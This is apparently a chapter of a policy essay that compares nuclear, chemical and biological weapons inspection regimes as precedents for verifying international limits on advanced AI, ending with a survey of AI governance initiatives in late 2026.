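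An independent institution can also keep working when relations between its members deteriorate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of Russia's declared chemical weapons until Russia finished in 2017, three years after it annexed Crimea. It did the same in the United States until 2023. By then, American and Russian inspectors had stopped visiting each other's nuclear bases. The OPCW's independence probably explains only part of why chemical inspections continued for longer, since both countries also wanted to get rid of ageing chemical weapons.

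No institution can give states a shared interest in restraint. If two rival states would both rather race, an impartial inspector can only report that they are doing so. Inspectors also cannot compel a great power to do anything. They can report a violation to other governments, but must rely on those governments to act.

### Nuclear inspections and the Security Council

A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons has to declare all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors check the accounts, take measurements, and install seals and cameras that would reveal tampering between visits. If a state's information seems inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection at another site. If a state has accepted the Additional Protocol, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. The state can reject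 individual inspectors and restrict what they see in order to protect commercial secrets.

The inspectors' findings go to the director general and then to a board of 35 governments, which votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. The board can suspend the agency's assistance and refer the case to the Security Council. Only the Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every country.

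This procedure has had mixed results. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which only called on North Korea to comply and imposed no sanctions until 2006. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002, but the board did not refer Iran until February 2006. Sanctions followed that December. In 2011 the board referred Syria over the site that Israel had bombed, and the Council did nothing.

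Even in the Iranian case, more than four years passed between exposure and sanctions. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a follower that cheated from the start would catch up in 12 months. An AI agency would have to act much faster, perhaps by having penalties follow automatically from its findings. For example, the two governments could agree in advance that rented computing would stop as soon as the agency reported a refused inspection, without a political vote.

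The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five nuclear-weapon states the NPT recognises. They accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer, and they can veto any Council penalty against themselves or their allies. If an AI agency relied on the Council to enforce its decisions, the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, could veto any penalty against themselves.

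### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright for all its members, including the great powers. The United States, Russia and China all accept routine inspections of their chemical plants. The OPCW normally carries out about 240 industry inspections a year, choosing from roughly 5,000 declared sites worldwide.

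Companies had several reasons to accept this. In the 1980s Iraq made chemical weapons with materials and equipment from Western suppliers, which embarrassed the whole industry. American chemical companies began advising the negotiators, and at a conference in Canberra in 1989 industry representatives from many countries endorsed a ban. The treaty would also let companies keep making chemicals for peaceful purposes, including some that could be used in weapons.

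It also made staying out expensive. From 2000, members could no longer trade certain weapons ingredients with countries outside the treaty. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe report that American companies risked losing $600 million a year if excluded from these markets. The industry therefore lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, this rule gave companies a financial reason to accept an agreement.

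The inspections are limited in ways that matter to a business. For a plant that makes the less dangerous listed chemicals, the country gets five days' notice and the visit lasts at most 24 hours. For sites with more dangerous chemicals, the country gets 48 hours' notice and the visit can last up to four days. Inspectors can also set their chemical analyser to report only whether listed substances are present, so it does not reveal the rest of a company's recipe.

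The treaty's most intrusive provision is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand a visit to any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, although it can delay entry to the site itself for more than four days.

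At the site, the state can use managed access, a set of methods for answering the inspectors' question without showing them everything. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. If it withholds something, it must make a reasonable effort to prove compliance another way. British officials developed much of this approach through practice inspections at their own military sites.

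No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A request could expose the intelligence behind it. If the inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent, and it could demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but an unused right provides no evidence of how effective managed access would be between hostile powers.

The United States has also weakened the right in its own law. A 1998 act lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. If an AI treaty granted equally broad access, national legislatures could weaken it in the same way when they put the treaty into law.

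The OPCW was able to assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria without a challenge inspection. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW into who had used chemical weapons there. The next year the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for a government that had used nerve gas. An institution whose members decide by majority can therefore reach a finding that a great power opposes, even if the penalty that follows is weak.

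OPCW inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed the chemical weapons it declared and still miss a small supply that it kept. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW had verified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, an attacker used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia.

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the great powers could accept this because they had little use for the weapons, which might infect the attacker's own side and were a weaker deterrent than nuclear weapons. British analysts thought that biological weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". A ban also denied poorer states a cheap weapon of mass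 destruction. The signatories doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret programme.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification. By 2001 their chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants, and created an organisation to make random visits to declared sites and investigate suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that further changes would not make it acceptable.

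American officials' main objections were that the protocol would not catch cheats, would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets, and would weaken export controls. Commercial secrecy was a real concern, because a drug company may spend years improving the microbe that makes its product, and an inspector who took a sample could grow more of it. American drug companies opposed routine visits, and the negotiators had already given inspected sites a great deal of control over access.

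But Britain, Germany and Switzerland also had large drug industries, and they were willing to continue with the protocol. British officials had also tested visits at working sites and concluded that managed access could protect companies. If commercial secrecy had been decisive, we would expect more opposition from these countries.

Biodefence probably did more to set the United States apart. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and planned to make a more dangerous form of anthrax. Officials said the work was defensive, but the protocol could have required them to declare some of it and explain it to foreign inspectors.

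The dispute over export controls was partly economic. The Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western countries, coordinates limits on exports of equipment and materials that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Iran, China and several other states wanted the protocol to loosen these limits and give them better access to biotechnology. The United States refused to weaken the group. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, this disagreement could have blocked the protocol even if the United States had accepted the inspections.

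### Whether economic value explains the differences

The three treaties provide for very different inspections. Lost income can't explain the difference, because all three industries earn large incomes and none of the treaties took much of that income away.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian income given up | Little | Little | Little |
| What a sample can reveal | Amount and type of nuclear material | Whether a listed chemical is present | Possibly the organism that makes the product |
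| Military secrets at risk | Few outside the nuclear programme | Few, once a state has declared its weapons | Biodefence research |
| Routine inspection of great powers | Only at sites they offer | Yes | None |

For inspections, the kind of secret an industry holds matters more than the industry's size. The chemical industry had larger sales than the drug industry when each treaty was under negotiation, but inspectors could test for a banned chemical without learning how the rest of the plant worked. A biological sample, by contrast, could reveal the product. Biological inspection was also harder because states with biodefence programmes had a legitimate reason to do work that would look suspicious, and because some bacteria can be grown or destroyed within days.

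AI resembles biology in these respects. A copied model, like a copied microbe, could give a competitor much of the original's value. Research on defending computer networks involves finding ways to attack them. An AI treaty might also take away a large part of an industry's income, which none of the three treaties did. Companies would then have reason to resist inspectors to protect both their secrets and their income, and managed access could protect only the secrets.

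### An AI agency modelled on the nuclear one

Vaynman and Volpe consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed because they place AI in the dead zone, where inspections thorough enough to verify a limit would expose too many other secrets. An independent agency would have the same problem, because its international staff could leak secrets, as a rival's inspectors could.

The objection is strong against an agency that has to judge what each model is for, but weaker against one that counts chips or checks declared training runs, because it would see much less. Emery-Xu and colleagues also favour simple rules for this reason. If an agreement prohibits any computing above a set amount, inspectors don't have to argue about whether a particular use is acceptable. But a simple rule would also restrict harmless commercial work, so the parties would lose income in return for limiting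 the agency's access.

Emery-Xu and colleagues would ask five questions about any such agency: how quickly it could discover cheating, how long a cheating state would need to gain a decisive lead, whether other states could stop the programme in that time, what position each great power would be in if the agreement collapsed, and how to get from the present situation to the proposed one. The fourth question is easy to overlook. If a treaty moved most of the world's data centres to one country, that country would gain from the treaty's collapse, so others might refuse to sign even if the inspections were excellent.

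They are too pessimistic when they say that great powers have not submitted to inspections as invasive as the IAEA's, because the Chemical Weapons Convention subjects those powers to invasive inspections. The chemical record fits better with their point about substitutes, since states with nuclear weapons could do without nerve gas. An AI agency would therefore have a precedent for its inspections, but not for persuading great powers to give up something they considered irreplaceable.

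Companies rather than governments still do most advanced AI work, which makes an agency somewhat more practical. A government can allow inspectors into a private company without opening its own military laboratories, and it can fine a company that refuses. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as governments take more control of AI. An agreement that covered only companies could speed up that shift by giving governments a reason to move the most sensitive work into state laboratories.

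### The cartel of leading states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe would start with their "AI cartel" of leading states and companies rather than a global agency. Its members would audit each other's compliance with the standards that keep military AI distinct from civilian AI, and make these standards a condition of supplying military AI to other countries. The cartel would be modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for exporting nuclear technology.

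Companies might join to protect their sales, as they did in three other cases. Timber companies can charge more for wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, and AI companies might similarly accept standards that government buyers would pay for. Chemical companies supported their treaty because they feared losing markets. In the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds that finance wars out of legal trade, governments provide customs checks that companies could not organise themselves.

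The main limit of these examples is that none of the arrangements required members to stop improving their most profitable product. Companies still sell certified timber and diamonds, and chemical companies gave up little legitimate business. The cartel's purpose is to keep military AI recognisable, so it would not require this either. It might therefore attract companies without slowing the race for more capable models.

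Another weakness of markers is that a state could cheat by leaving them out. Inspectors who found a marker would know that the system was military, but they would learn nothing from its absence and would have to examine apparently civilian systems to catch the cheating. Vaynman and Volpe also want regular audits of military AI and monitoring of the places where developers build it. Their own theory predicts that states in the dead zone would refuse these kinds of access.

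They acknowledge in a footnote that the cartel can work only if a secret lead is short and brings only a limited advantage, being first to AGI does not let a state eliminate its rivals, and the rules do not expose damaging corporate information. These conditions describe a world in which AI is commercially valuable but not decisive in war. If governments believe that AI could be decisive, the cartel is likely to fail for the same reason as a treaty.

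The Nuclear Suppliers Group is also an imperfect precedent. Its members mainly restrict what others can buy, while the AI cartel would need the United States and China to restrain each other. A cartel of sellers can also relax long-standing rules for a large customer. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, after the United States pressed for a nuclear trade deal. The AI cartel would not be an independent institution either, because companies would help write the standards that kept competitors out. Without outside auditors, others would have no reason to trust its findings.

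### A club, verified limits or a monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three ways states could govern military AI. Under the first, which they call NPT+, a club of a few powers would keep the most advanced AI, prevent others from acquiring it and agree on how to use it. The club would compensate excluded countries, for example with online access to models. The second would apply verified limits on development to everyone. Under the third, an international monopoly, one shared body would control the most advanced AI or the resources needed to build it.

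| Regime | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Club (NPT+) | Great powers keep their advantage, and inspectors need not enter their laboratories | Members can go on racing each other |
| Verified limits | Restrains every developer | Needs the most intrusive inspections and keeps rivals close together |
| International monopoly | Inspectors only have to look for forbidden resources, not judge how each is used | Whoever captures the monopoly gains enormous power |

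The club is the easiest to create and has the best historical support, but it would do the least to slow a race between the United States and China. It could be enough if the danger levelled off, as it did to some extent with nuclear warheads. Once the superpowers could survive an attack and retaliate, another thousand warheads added little. But if each better AI model kept bringing large gains, the United States and China would keep taking risks inside the club.

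Commercial pressure also weakens clubs over time. During the Cold War, Western states strictly limited exports of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. After the Soviet threat disappeared, a looser body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced CoCom. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect members and their companies to press for more sales whenever the danger seems to recede. The pressure would be greater for AI than for missile parts, because AI has far more customers.

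Verified limits would restrain the leaders, but they could also let other states catch up. More states would then be just below the cap, and each could gain a lead by cheating.

The monopoly has a precedent in American plans of 1946. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone could not keep nations from secretly using nuclear plants to make weapons. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous stage of nuclear production. Inspectors could then treat any private or national uranium mine as a violation, whatever its owner intended. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

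In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan added swift punishment for violations and allowed no country to veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first. It also expected a Western majority to control the authority and interfere in the Soviet economy. In December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

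Mistrust and disagreement over the order of concessions were enough to defeat the plan, even though there were no commercial nuclear power stations in 1946 and the authority would have taken over an industry that did not yet have shareholders. An institution with a monopoly on AI would have to take over or supervise some of the world's most valuable companies.

But a monopoly has one economic advantage over a ban, because it can keep the technology's income and divide it between the states. Suppose AI returns 14 to state A and 6 to state B in the two-state game. A full ban would cost them 20 together, while avoiding the race would be worth only 12, so no payment between them could make both willing to sign. Now suppose one shared programme earns the same 20, they split its cost of 2, and each faces a danger of 2 from it. Since racing gives A 8 and B nothing, both would prefer the monopoly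 if A received between 11 and 17 of the income and B received the rest.

The example leaves out the hardest part, which is the value of controlling the programme. A government that received its full share of the income could still fear that a rival would take over the body and use its AI as a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring several countries to consent, through digital keys, before a large training run could start, and putting the data centres where any great power could destroy them. Researchers have not yet proved that the technology behind the keys is secure. Leaving the data centres exposed makes a dispute over the monopoly more dangerous, since a government might attack them before a rival took away its ability to do so.

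Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to choose among the three. Timing may matter more than the choice. Verified limits are easiest to agree on before any country has a large lead to protect, and the same seems true of a monopoly. By the time Baruch spoke, the United States already had the bomb. President Truman insisted, despite Robert Oppenheimer's warnings, that the Soviet Union would never build one, but it did in 1949.

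### What exists in late 2026

Governments have begun to ask for an AI agency, but nobody has created one. On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway jointly called for control of the most advanced models. They asked companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), they also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister compared this body to the IAEA.

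The comparison is ambitious for a text that establishes no agency, thresholds or compulsory tests. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders who endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, South Africa and the European Commission, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer an agency within the United Nations but wants to leave this open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved, according to enikos.gr's *AI*. The text contains no call to slow down AI, which probably made it easier to sign.

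On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the next initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

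The Paris Call is not binding. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, said he had no objection to the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. The call might still help prepare for a future inspectorate, which would need agreed ways to test and compare models. The signatories plan a public collection of risk assessments in a common format.

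On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with common safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for the oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. His term was due to end a few weeks later, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The UN already has a scientific panel that collects evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue in which every country can speak, according to Báo Mới's *LHQ kêu gọi hợp tác thiết lập các cơ chế kiểm soát*, but neither carries out inspections.

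American opposition is a serious obstacle. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. An agency without the United States could still develop tests and inspect its members' companies, but it could not assure China that American developers were holding back. China would therefore have little reason to let it inspect Chinese developers.

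The European Commission has the strongest powers in force, although it regulates companies rather than enforcing a treaty. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, if necessary with access to their source code. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

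The income from selling AI makes inspection easier, as the income from selling chemicals did. A company that wants European customers has a reason to let the Commission examine its model. But it can avoid the examination by not selling the model in Europe. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, as well as research before a model's release. The Commission would therefore have no power over a model that a government secretly trained for its armed forces.

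None of these arrangements gives anyone the right to inspect a rival state's AI. The OPCW can send inspectors to American and Chinese chemical plants, but no international body can demand entry to a data centre in either country.
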